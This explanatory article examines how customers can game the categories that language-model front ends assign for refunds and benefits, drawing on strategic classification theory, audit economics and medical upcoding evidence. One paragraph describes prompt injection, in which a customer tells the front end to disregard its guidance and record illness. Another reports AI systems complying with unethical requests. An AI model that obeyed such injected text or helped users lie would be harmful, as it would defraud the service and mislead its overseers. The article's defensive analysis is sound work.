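# How customers can game the categories a language model assigns, and how to prevent it

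## How a language model and a rule engine share a decision

Many companies and public agencies now let people describe their case in ordinary words, then decide, often within seconds, what refund, benefit or insurance payment they get. These services commonly combine two programs. The front end is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write prose. It talks with the customer and turns their account into a few fixed values. The back end is a rule engine, which applies the service's rules to those values. It is deterministic, so the same values always give the same outcome.

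The most important value is usually a category, which is one label from a fixed list that the back end accepts. Each label, such as "cancelled because of illness", has its own consequences for the customer. Gaming means getting a more favourable category than the true facts warrant, through false statements, omissions or wording. When it succeeds, the back end can work correctly and still pay the wrong person. This makes the service harder to audit, because the rules are the easiest part to verify and the error happens before they are applied.

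### Why services split the work

Either program could do the whole job alone, but *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with each approach. A rule engine alone gives people a series of questions with buttons. Nothing needs interpreting and anyone can trace the result, but users have to translate their situation into the system's vocabulary, and many can't. The Danish government's Covid-19 guideline for people who had been near an infected person was essentially a decision tree, yet many citizens were unsure how to read it and rang a helpline, where some waited for hours. A language model alone makes the conversation easy but can't guarantee that the rules are applied correctly. It may find the right passage of law and still fail to apply the prescribed test to the person's facts.

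*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes the same division of labour for Californian food benefits, with language models handling varied human prose and logical solvers handling the rules that somebody must later be able to trace. Salesforce, which sells customer service software, had commercial reasons to rebuild its agent product around this split, and made the new version generally available in February 2026. Under the old design, the same request could take a different route each time, compliance reviewers will not accept "the agent decided" as an explanation, and every step required a call to the model.

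Accuracy is another reason to use a rule engine, though it is becoming a weaker one. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) gave models tax, housing, immigration and airline baggage rules to apply. On the hard baggage cases, OpenAI's o3 got about 38% right when it answered directly, and about 91% when it wrote the rules as a program, with worked examples to follow, and a solver ran the program. On the hard tax calculations, no model scored above 44.4% by any method. But those models date from 2025, and newer ones have closed similar gaps quickly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report that GPT-5.4's score on a set of construction insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no new version number. They conclude that a score could also fall without notice, which seems right, though their company sells a rule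 engine and so has an interest in that conclusion. A rule engine's consistency from month to month is a better reason to use one than its accuracy.

None of this bears on whether the values that reach the back end are true.

### One request, from free text to payment

A hypothetical airline refunds the full fare to customers who cancel because of illness and nothing to customers who cancel because their plans have changed. A customer writes: "I was meant to fly to Denver on Friday but I've been in bed with flu since Tuesday. Can I get my money back? Booking K7Q2."

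The front end extracts two values from this, the booking number K7Q2 and the reason "illness". A type check then confirms that the booking number has four characters and that the reason is a label on the airline's list. "Flu" would fail because it isn't on the list, and the front end would have to try again. The back end looks up the booking and finds a $400 fare and a flight that has not yet left. Its rule is to refund the fare if the reason is illness, so the customer gets $400. This last step always gives the same result for the same values. But the back end receives only the label "illness" as the reason, without the details about the bed and the flu.

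The prototype that Chalkidis and colleagues built for the Covid-19 guideline works this way, but takes more care in turning the user's words into input for the rules. Its back end runs a formal model of the guideline that determines, at each point, which questions are open and which answers each one allows. The user can click an option or type freely. The software sends typed text to an interpreter, together with the current question and the other open ones. The interpreter returns a value for the current question and sometimes values for others, which the software queues until the user confirms them. One user, asked whether they lived with the infected person, typed "No way, it is my neighbor". The prototype recorded this as "No" and displayed that reading under the answer, beside a small pencil icon for correcting it.

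If the interpreter had returned "Yes", which is also a permitted answer, it would have passed the type check, and the engine would have applied the rules for people who share a home with the patient. Chalkidis and colleagues write that the engine cannot skip an obligation or reach a conclusion that the rules forbid, but it "cannot reject a value that is correctly typed yet incorrectly inferred". The interpreter also doesn't attach a confidence score that would let the software stop doubtful readings. Their evidence is the logic of the algorithm, and they have not yet evaluated the chatbot on realistic cases.

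To catch errors, the prototype lets users confirm and edit the software's interpretation of what they wrote. This should work well against misreading, because a person asking for health advice wants the software to get the facts right. It doesn't stop customers from lying, because confirmation protects the decision only when the customer benefits from accurate facts, and a customer seeking a refund often doesn't. For example, a healthy airline customer who writes "flu" will confirm "Reason: illness" when it appears on the screen.

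Some values are much less exposed than others, depending on their provenance, the record of where each fact came from: the customer, a company database or a third party. In Salesforce's worked example of a bank transfer, the customer names the amount, but code compares it with the transfer limit and the available balance. Talking up one's balance gains nothing, because the bank holds the figure. Cancellations are more mixed. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer service agents, includes a fictional airline that permits cancellation on any of four grounds:

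- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
- the customer has travel insurance and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

An airline can check everything on that list against its own records except the last item, the reason, which only the customer knows. (The test has no back end in the sense used here. The booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so the language model has to do both jobs.) In a test dialogue from *ReIn* (2026), a paper on how conversational agents recover from errors, the assistant tells a passenger that the airline cannot modify a basic economy booking, but that the booking includes travel insurance. The passenger replies that they are not feeling well and would like to use the insurance to cancel. A healthy passenger could have sent the same message, so the assistant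 has little evidence for judging whether the reason is true.

### Where such systems are in use

Companies are moving refunds to automated agents. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, December 1, 2026) covers new refund agents in the customer service product of Amazon's cloud business.

Insurers have gone further with automation. Lemonade, an American insurer, reported that at the end of 2025 its claims bot took 96% of first notices of loss and that about 55% of claims ran automatically from start to finish. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports 49.7% for German pet insurance claims in 2025. The pet claims depend less on the customer's account than a sick note by chat would, because software reads the uploaded invoice, compares fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and passes uncertain cases to staff. Allianz's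 *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of seven AI agents that handles claims for food spoiled in Australian storms, with a person making the final payout decision.

Public benefits are at an earlier stage. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, some American states are introducing chatbots for questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Florida's lawmakers have budgeted for an AI check of eligibility for food benefits, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on the intake of unemployment claims. The concern reported in the article is wrongful denial. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid has the same concern in its *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, and wants a person to make every final denial and a fast track to approval where there are clear signs of an exemption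 from the new work requirements. That priority is sensible for people who could lose their health cover, but if the clear sign comes from the applicant's own words, a confident false claim gets less scrutiny than a hesitant true one. The group also recognises the risk of gaming, and includes "How could someone game this system?" among its questions for security planning.

### Five things a customer can do

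At the invented airline, a customer who wants the refund has five quite different options, and not all of them are fraud.

The most obvious way to game the categories is to misreport, which means making a false statement of fact to get a particular category. For example, someone with a wedding to attend might write "I have the flu". This counts as gaming under any definition.

A customer can also leave a fact out. Suppose someone has a fever on Monday, recovers by Wednesday, and cancels Friday's flight because of a work meeting. The customer writes, "I came down with a fever this week and need to cancel," which is true. Hiding the recovery to get the refund is as much gaming as inventing the flu was. But a customer who didn't know the recovery mattered, and whom the front end never asked about it, might write the same sentence. The airline loses $400 either way, but in the innocent case it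 is mostly at fault for not asking.

Customers can also use framing, which is wording or argument that adds no facts but may change the category. For example, a customer with a panic disorder writes that a psychiatric condition is an illness like any other, so the airline should give the refund. Customers are entitled to argue their case, and this one may well be right if the airline has never defined "illness". Honest customers also need to argue when the model has misread them. Framing becomes gaming when the facts already settle the category but the wording produces a different one, as when a customer who is tired after a long week writes "acute fatigue" and the front end records an illness. How clear this distinction is depends on the airline's definition, so some of what looks like manipulation is the result of a badly drafted category.

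A customer can also insert instructions to the model, such as a line telling the front end to disregard its guidance and record the reason as illness. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The line contains no evidence about the trip and no argument about the rule, so an honest claim never needs it, and using it to get an unwarranted refund is gaming. A customer who is really ill and uses it gets only what the airline owed them, though nobody could tell that from the label. Injected instructions leave a trace in the text that technical safeguards can look for, while a well-told lie about the flu may not.

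Finally, a customer can change the situation so that the category becomes true. The rules of one test airline, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reprints, allow this in two ways. Passengers can buy travel insurance at booking for $30 each, which gives a full refund if they have to cancel for health or weather reasons. They can also change cabin, even from basic economy, and a business class ticket can always be cancelled. So a passenger with a cheap ticket that can't be cancelled can pay to move to business class and then cancel. This is legitimate, and every value that reaches the back end is true. If the airline wants to stop it, it should change the rule.

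### The airline's monthly bill

The invented airline, whose figures are also invented, receives 10,000 cancellation requests a month, all on $400 fares. Of these customers, 1,000 are really ill. The other 9,000 have changed their plans, and 900 of them say they are ill. For simplicity, the example assumes that the front end understands every customer correctly and that customers game the system only by misreporting their reason.

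The language model files 1,900 requests under illness. The rule engine applies its refund rule correctly to each one and pays out $760,000, including $360,000 to the 900 customers who were not ill.

Comparing all 10,000 conversations with their labels would reveal no mistakes, since everyone filed under illness did claim to be ill. Running the rules again would produce exactly the same payments. The loss shows up only in an audit, which checks a decided case against evidence the customer does not control, such as confirmation from a doctor's office. A thorough audit would find that 47% of the illness refunds went to healthy people.

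Customers receive $400 more in one category than in the other. A jump like this between adjacent categories, or at a cut-off, is called a notch, and here a customer can cross it by typing a few words. Even so, 8,100 of the 9,000 healthy customers told the truth and got nothing.

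## Working out when a customer gains by misdescribing a case

A healthy customer of the invented airline gains $400 by writing that they are ill. The lie is worth telling if the $400 outweighs the time, effort and moral discomfort involved and the risk that the airline finds out. A designer who puts rough figures on these can estimate which customers have a reason to lie, and how many claims the airline must check to remove that reason.

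### The standard model

Strategic classification is the theory of classifying people who know the rule and can change their features at a cost. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, introduced its standard model, a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features, which are the facts Jury can see about them. Contestant then decides whether to change those features. Jury wants to judge people by their original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest possible cost.

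If a person changes their features from x to y, their net gain is f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is the value of the outcome under the published rule and c(x, y) is the value of what they give up to make the change. The person's best response is the y with the highest net gain. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing. Someone it rejects finds the accepted y with the smallest c(x, y), and changes to it only if that c(x, y) is less than the value of being accepted.

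Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success in class. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Buying books isn't a lie, but parents who do this and customers who lie both gain if the result is worth more to them than what it takes to get it.

A designer who expects people to game a rule can adjust it to allow for that. Suppose an agency wants to pay $400 to everyone with a true score of at least 50 out of 100, and people can raise their score without becoming any more deserving, at $39 a point. They will buy up to ten points, for $390, but not eleven, which would cost $429. If the agency publishes a cut-off of 50, it will pay everyone with a true score of at least 40. If it publishes a cut-off of 60 instead, it will pay exactly the people it meant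 to pay, because a person on 50 will buy the ten points they need, but a person on 49 would need eleven.

The expense falls entirely on people who qualify. Everyone who scores between 50 and 59 has to buy points to get the award the agency intended them to have. If their scores are evenly spread, they spend $214.50 each on average, more than half the award. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call this the "cost of strategy". They also show that it can be avoided if the chance of acceptance rises gently enough with the score, because then nobody gains enough from a few extra points to pay for them. But this requires a lottery, and a back end that must give equal inputs equal outcomes can't run one. And once everyone was reporting their true score, the agency would be tempted to go back to a sharp cut-off.

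The basic idea has some support from real data. Hardt and colleagues tested it on review spam from a Brazilian social network. A classifier designed to account for gaming did better than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of what spammers lose by changing their messages. Spammers do lose something real, though, since removing the link from a message to get past the filter defeats the purpose of sending it.

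### Why the model fits free text badly

Moving the cut-off works because scores are ordered and each further point costs more money. Customers' reasons for cancelling have neither property.

A manipulation graph suits "illness", "bereavement" and "change of plans" better than a scale does, because these categories have no order and the airline has no stricter version of "illness" to move to. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) describes a graph whose nodes are all the possible sets of features and whose links show which changes are feasible. In the version used by *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), a person whom the rule would reject moves to any favourable node within reach. An airline could sketch its own graph in an afternoon. It would link "change of plans" to "illness", because the customer supplies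 the reason, but would link nothing to "the airline cancelled the flight", because that value comes from the airline's own records.

The bigger difficulty is estimating manipulation cost, or how hard it is for a customer to misdescribe a case. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) notes that researchers usually model this cost as a distance between the old features and the new ones, so larger changes are treated as harder. That assumption doesn't suit written descriptions. "I have the flu" and "I had the flu" differ by one word and might lead to different refunds, and claiming a hospital stay takes no more typing than claiming a cold.

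Braverman and Garg observe that no fixed rule can tell the two starting points apart when a customer can make the change without effort or expense. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this for social services that score people partly on what they report about themselves. Without audits, any fixed scoring rule that uses self-reported facts gives someone a reason to lie. To remove that reason, the airline would have to stop asking why people cancel, and either refund everyone or refund no one.

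### When an unverifiable statement carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative, depending on how far the sender and the receiver want the same thing.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. Someone asking a health chatbot for advice is in roughly this position. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when interests partly align, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

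For example, an airline asks passengers with a bad knee how much extra time they need to change planes. True needs range evenly from 0 to 100 minutes. The airline wants to give each passenger exactly what they need, and each passenger would like ten minutes more than that, but not an hour more, because they don't want a long wait. If the airline believed exact figures, everyone would add ten minutes. But it can trust the answers if it only lets passengers choose between "a little" and "a lot". Passengers who need less than 30 minutes say "a little" and get 15, the average for their group. The others say "a lot" and get 65. A passenger who needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 minutes from either offer, so they don't mind which they get. Passengers who need less than 30 prefer the shorter time and those who need more prefer the longer one, so nobody has a reason to lie. The airline learns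 which group each passenger is in, though not exactly how much time they need.

Refunds are different, because the customer wants the $400 whether or not they are ill. If writing one sentence gets them the money and has no downside, every customer who cares only about money will write it, and the airline will then learn nothing from it.

Yet illness claims are informative in the airline's monthly figures, where 10% of all customers who cancel are ill, but 53% of those who say they are ill are telling the truth. This is because most healthy customers don't claim to be ill, so lying must have some drawback for them, or at least seem to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, communication in which people can withhold facts but can't lie, because the receiver can verify what they say. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission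 with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, shows that as the drawback of misreporting shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. A service that makes lying easier therefore learns less from what its customers write, even if its language model interprets every word correctly.

### The break-even audit rate

An airline that can't make the words more expensive can check some of the claims. Suppose it audits a share p of illness claims, picked at random, and an audit always finds a lie. A healthy customer who claims illness bears the manipulation cost c whatever happens. With probability 1 − p no audit follows, and they gain G. With probability p the airline catches them, so they get no refund and pay a penalty F. On average, the lie earns

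(1 − p)G − pF − c

and the truth earns nothing. The two are equal when p(G + F) = G − c, so the break-even audit rate is

p* = (G − c) / (G + F)

At any higher rate, a customer who lies loses money on average. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive the same condition within a broader model, where the designer chooses the classifier and the audits together.

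At the airline, G is $400. Let c be $20, for the few minutes it takes to write the message and the bother of keeping the story consistent. If there is no penalty, a customer who gets caught loses only a refund the airline never owed them, and the airline has to audit 95% of illness claims. A $400 penalty lowers the rate to 47.5%, and a $2,000 penalty lowers it to about 16%.

A designer can read G off the rules, but F takes more care. Only penalties the airline will really impose count towards F, so a fine it writes into its terms and conditions but never collects adds nothing. The law may also cap the penalty. If audits find only 80% of lies, the airline has to divide p* by 0.8. With a $400 penalty, this raises the required audit rate from 47.5% to about 59%. With no penalty, the required rate is 119%, so lying would be profitable even if the airline audited every claim.

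The audits also have to cover every claim that a customer could have gained by making falsely. Estornell and colleagues show that, where everyone above a threshold gets the resource, the best policy for discouraging lies is to audit all such claims at the same rate. If the airline audited "illness" heavily and "bereavement" lightly, and both paid a full refund, liars would claim bereavement instead. Auditing claims that the airline's own records already prove is a waste.

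With a $400 penalty, the airline would start by auditing about 900 of its 1,900 monthly illness claims. If that deterred every liar, 1,000 claims would remain and it would audit 475 of them. At $30 each, those audits would cost $14,250 a month, compared with the $360,000 that now goes to healthy customers. But all 475 of those customers would really be ill. A manager who saw the audits find no false claims month after month might well cancel them, and the lying would resume. The formula depends on customers knowing the audit rate and expecting it to last.

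More auditing can do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, total welfare is highest at the audit rate that just deters gaming. They also find that a company will prefer severe penalties and few audits if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more audits. This is a good reason to distrust the 16% figure, even though it looks cheap, since an ill customer who can't find the paperwork would face a $2,000 penalty.

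Their model also includes an honest way to get the same result, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose the airline let anyone cancel for a $150 fee. A healthy customer could then get back $250 of the fare without lying, so lying would gain them only $130 more, after its $20 cost. With a $400 penalty, the break-even rate would fall from 47.5% to about 16%.

### Language models make persuasive text cheaper

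Customers can use language models too. The best evidence on how this affects written claims comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for some 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored a large sample of the applications, mainly on how closely each one was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less for the work. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to $14.85.

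Employers had good reason to lose interest in tailored applications. Before ChatGPT, these took more time to write, and freelancers who put in that time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, an application's tailoring score no longer predicted a good result. Applications written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for applications from before ChatGPT, and the AI-written ones that took longer to produce scored lower. Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

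These freelancers were not necessarily lying, and the simulation describes a complete loss of the signal, which the real market had not reached. But the finding applies to refund claims in one respect. Most of the old applications had taken less than two minutes, so even a very small effort had been informative. Similarly, a detailed, well-ordered account of an illness may once have been weak evidence of honesty because inventing one was tedious, but a language model removes that effort.

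Models can also advise people on what to change. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and public assistance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 told each person how to divide their effort between features such as education and income, without seeing the decision rule. In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the theory's best response. GPT-5 could exceed the theory because the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. In public assistance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 matched the theory at 0.22, mainly by telling people to lower their income. For loans, the models' advice added at most 0.01, compared with 0.095 for the theory.

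No real people took part, the features were numbers, and stronger models have since replaced the three tested. Even so, the results suggest that keeping a rule secret offers limited protection when customers can use a model to guess what the rule rewards.

The effect of making claims easier to write depends on what c was before. The table gives the break-even audit rate for the $400 refund when a convincing claim takes $150, $20 or $0 worth of effort.

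| Penalty | c = $150 | c = $20 | c = $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95% | 100% |
| $400 | 31.3% | 47.5% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 16.7% |

For a one-line flu claim, c was already close to zero, so a chatbot changes almost nothing. Services have the most to lose if they have relied on long forms, personal statements or detailed incident reports to discourage people.

### Why most people still tell the truth

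With no audits, every healthy customer at the airline could gain $380 by lying, but nine in ten tell the truth. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but that much honesty is realistic. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 experimental studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but researchers can use the average report to estimate how much the group lied. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this held even when the stakes were 500 times higher.

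Abeler and colleagues tested competing explanations in new experiments with over 1,600 people. The only explanations consistent with the results were those in which people want both to be honest and to look honest. Participants lied less when the experimenter could see the true result, and much more when high-paying draws were common. Raising the chance of such a draw from 10% to 60% increased the share of people who falsely reported one by almost 30 percentage points. If the same holds for refunds, false flu claims should be most frequent in flu season, when they are also hardest to notice.

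People seem to care less about looking honest when they aren't reporting to a person. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), people flipped a coin ten times at home and could earn up to 20 Swiss francs by reporting successes. The estimated cheating rate was 7.6% among those who reported to a person by voice call and 23.4% among those who filled in an online form. People who sent text messages to a human were about as honest as the callers, so typing wasn't the cause. Those who reported to an automated voice system were little more honest than those who used the form. In a second experiment, people who had reported suspiciously good luck were more likely to choose the form over a call.

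The voice system only played recordings, whereas a modern language model can hold a conversation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that showed awareness of the situation than when they were alone. A front end that asks sensible follow-up questions might therefore get more honest answers than a form does. But customers may also use AI to lie for them. Petrova (2025), in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, reports on a study in *Nature* which found that people behave more dishonestly when an AI system does the task for them, and that such systems comply with unethical requests more often than humans do. Asking a chatbot to write the sick note may therefore make lying less uncomfortable as well as easier.

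Moral discomfort is part of the manipulation cost, so c differs between customers. The $20 figure applies to someone with no scruples. The 8,100 healthy customers who told the truth behaved as if their cost was $400 or more, which would make their break-even audit rate zero. But some of them may not have known that illness would get them a refund, or may have feared a check that the airline never makes.

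This means a lower audit rate can still deter many customers. If the airline audits 20% of illness claims and charges a $400 penalty, the expected loss from a lie is $160, so only customers whose manipulation cost is below $240 still gain. Those with costs between $240 and $400 stop lying. Deterring even the least scrupulous customer takes a 47.5% audit rate, but a lower rate can be sensible. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when people differ in what they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them. A gradual response is also more realistic. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that models of perfectly rational people predict abrupt jumps in behaviour that often don't appear in real data.

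But an airline can't count on the same share of honest customers every year. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, criticise earlier models for treating manipulation costs as fixed, when current decisions affect future costs. A customer whose false claim succeeded knows which words worked, and may feel less uneasy about using them again. Switching from phone staff to a chatbot could matter even more. In the coin experiment, the lying rate tripled when a form replaced a call. If the airline had measured its 10% lying rate while staff still answered the phone, and the chatbot also tripled it, false claims would rise from 900 a month to 2,700, and the monthly loss from $360,000 to $1,080,000, with no change to the refund rule.

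## What upcoding shows about categories that set payment

Figures on how often customers lie to refund chatbots are scarce, but medicine has decades of records on a similar problem. Hospitals and health insurers are paid according to the diagnosis codes they record for patients. Upcoding means recording a case under a code that pays more than the correct one. Economists have used millions of patient records to measure how much payment influences the choice of code, but they have found it much harder to establish how many codes are false.

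### From diagnosis to payment

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has paid hospitals a fixed price per stay since 1983. Doctors describe the patient's condition in a chart, and the hospital's coders translate the chart into standard diagnosis codes. A program called the grouper then assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group. Each group has a weight, and in simplified form

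payment = the hospital's base amount × the group's weight

The split resembles the airline's, with coders doing the front end's job and the grouper in the back end. But the coders work for the hospital, which receives the money.

Patients with the same main illness can fall into different groups if one of them has a complication. In 1988, a stay for a heart rhythm disorder had a weight of 0.85 with a complication and 0.59 without. At the 2001 base amount for city hospitals, $4,376, that difference was worth about $1,150.

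People on Medicare can also join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the plan a base amount for each member, multiplied by the member's risk score. The score adds up points for age, sex and each diagnosed condition, and averages 1.0 across traditional Medicare. With a base of $10,000 a year, the plan receives $13,000 for a member who scores 1.3. Adjusting payments this way is meant to stop plans from avoiding sick people, but the plans submit the diagnoses themselves. They can raise scores by paying doctors partly according to their patients' scores, sending nurses to members' homes, or searching old charts for conditions that nobody billed. Traditional Medicare pays doctors outside hospitals by the procedure, so those doctors have little reason to list every condition.

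Coding intensity is the number and severity of the diagnoses recorded for patients in a given state of health. It can rise through fuller coding, as when a doctor starts listing a patient's diabetes after years of leaving it out, or through false coding, as when a doctor lists diabetes the patient doesn't have. Both bring in the same extra money, and several of the best-known studies call both upcoding.

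### Codes follow prices

An economist could test whether money affects coding by changing the price of a code while the patients stay the same. Medicare came close to doing this in 1988. Until then, many diagnoses had a pair of codes, and the better-paid one covered patients with complications and everyone over 69. Officials found that age alone made little difference to costs, so they removed the age rule and recalculated the payment weights. On average, the price of the better-paid code rose 11.3% and the price of the other fell 6.2%.

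*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005) used a 20% sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991. The price gap between the two codes in a pair had widened a lot for some diagnoses and hardly at all for others, so Dafny compared the pairs with each other. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't have worked, because an unknown number of older patients without complications were supposed to move to the lower-paid code. Where the gap had widened more, hospitals put a larger share of patients in the better-paid code. On average, the wider gaps added 1.5 percentage points to that share among patients under 70 and 2.2 points among older patients. Dafny estimates the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year.

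Dafny found little sign that patients with the affected diagnoses had longer stays, more surgery or more intensive care, though spending on planned admissions rose somewhat. Hospitals didn't admit more of these patients either. So the study gives strong evidence that hospitals' coding responds to price, and responds more when the payment gap between paired codes is larger. It doesn't show that hospitals invented the additional complications. Before 1988, a complication in a 75-year-old didn't affect which of the paired codes applied, so hospitals may have left real ones unrecorded.

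That innocent explanation is much less plausible for birth weight, because a weight is a single number that can't be recorded more fully. Germany began paying hospitals by diagnosis-related group in 2003. For newborns, the group depends partly on birth weight, with eight cut-offs between 600 and 2,500 grams. A hospital receives about €13,500 more for a baby of 1,490 grams than for one of 1,510.

*What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) examined the official records of about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. In 2008, German hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams but only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. Jürges and Köberlein fitted a smooth curve to the weights around each payment cut-off and counted the surplus of babies just below the cut-off. They estimated that hospitals misrecorded the weights of 12,133 babies between 2003 and 2010 and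 received €114 million in undeserved payments.

More accurate scales could explain part of the shift, since staff used to round many weights to exactly 1,500 grams. But better scales would also have changed the pattern around 1,100 and 1,700 grams, where no money is at stake, and that pattern stayed the same. The new payments also had no visible effect on the recorded weights of stillborn babies, for whom hospitals receive no payment for newborn care. Some bunching below 1,000 and 1,500 grams existed before 2003, so money was probably not the only motive. Even so, this is about the strongest evidence of false recording that totals can provide. False recording is almost impossible to prove for any one baby, because newborns lose around a tenth of their weight in the first few days.

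Staff misrecorded the weights of only some babies near a cut-off, although they ran little risk of getting caught. They did it less for babies who were unlikely to survive, possibly because the hospital gets a flat €3,037 for a baby who dies within days. They did it more for babies who would need expensive care for their weight, which financial gain doesn't explain, because the extra payment is the same however much care the baby needs. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that people find it easier to cheat when cheating brings the payment closer to the real cost. This fits the experiments of Abeler and colleagues, in which people gave up money to be honest and to look honest.

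The false weights seem to have changed little besides the bill. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that being recorded below a cut-off did not lead to more or better care for babies.

Customs records show the same behaviour. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. For each additional percentage point of Chinese tax, the gap between the two records was about 3% larger. The gap was also larger when closely related products had a lower tax, which suggests that importers declared some goods under the lower-taxed code. The comparison is useful because the two records come from different sources. But it can't identify which shipments were mislabelled, and part of the gap comes from importers who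 understated the value of their goods.

### Separating heavy coding from poor health

A private plan's risk scores may be high because it codes heavily or because its members are sicker. To separate the two, Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, looked at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. That population doesn't get sicker when people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, so if its average score rises as they move, the private plans must be recording more illness for the same people.

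Take a county of 1,000 people who would average 1.00 under traditional Medicare, and suppose that private plans add 0.064 to anyone's score. With 200 people in private plans, the county's average is 1.0128. With 300, it is 1.0192. It makes no difference whether the healthy or the sick were the ones who switched. In symbols,

r(θ) = r₀ + ρθ

where θ is the share of people in private plans, r₀ is the average score if everyone were in traditional Medicare, and ρ is the amount that private coding adds. The slope of the line is therefore ρ, the number that Geruso and Layton wanted.

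The estimate uses data from 3,128 counties between 2006 and 2011, when private enrolment was growing fast, but at very different rates across counties. Private plans produced scores about 6.4% higher in a member's first year, and plans owned by doctors or hospitals produced scores about 16% higher. If the average increase had come from real illness, it would have been equivalent to 39% of everyone on Medicare developing diabetes.

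The method fails if people's health happened to worsen in the counties where private plans grew. Geruso and Layton have good evidence against this. Scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so a coding effect should appear a year after people switch. It did, and there was almost no effect in the year of the switch. Death rates and independently collected cancer figures did not change with private enrolment. Geruso and Layton also followed people in Massachusetts through their 65th birthday. Before then, the scores of those who went on to choose private plans and those who went on to choose traditional Medicare moved in parallel. They then diverged by about 10% within three years.

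Their estimate is the difference between two ways of recording the same people's diagnoses, neither of which is fully accurate. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) notes that traditional Medicare records too few diagnoses, and that researchers have no individual records labelled as upcoded or correct. Some of the 6.4% therefore probably reflects more complete coding rather than upcoding.

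Geruso and Layton reply that the government overpays either way, by about $10.2 billion a year before any correction, because officials set the payment for each condition from traditional Medicare's records. If doctors there list diabetes only in the worse cases, the payment will reflect those cases, and a plan that correctly lists a mild case will receive too much for it. A refund service could make the same mistake if it set its budget from claims made on an old paper form and then introduced a chatbot that asks everyone about their health.

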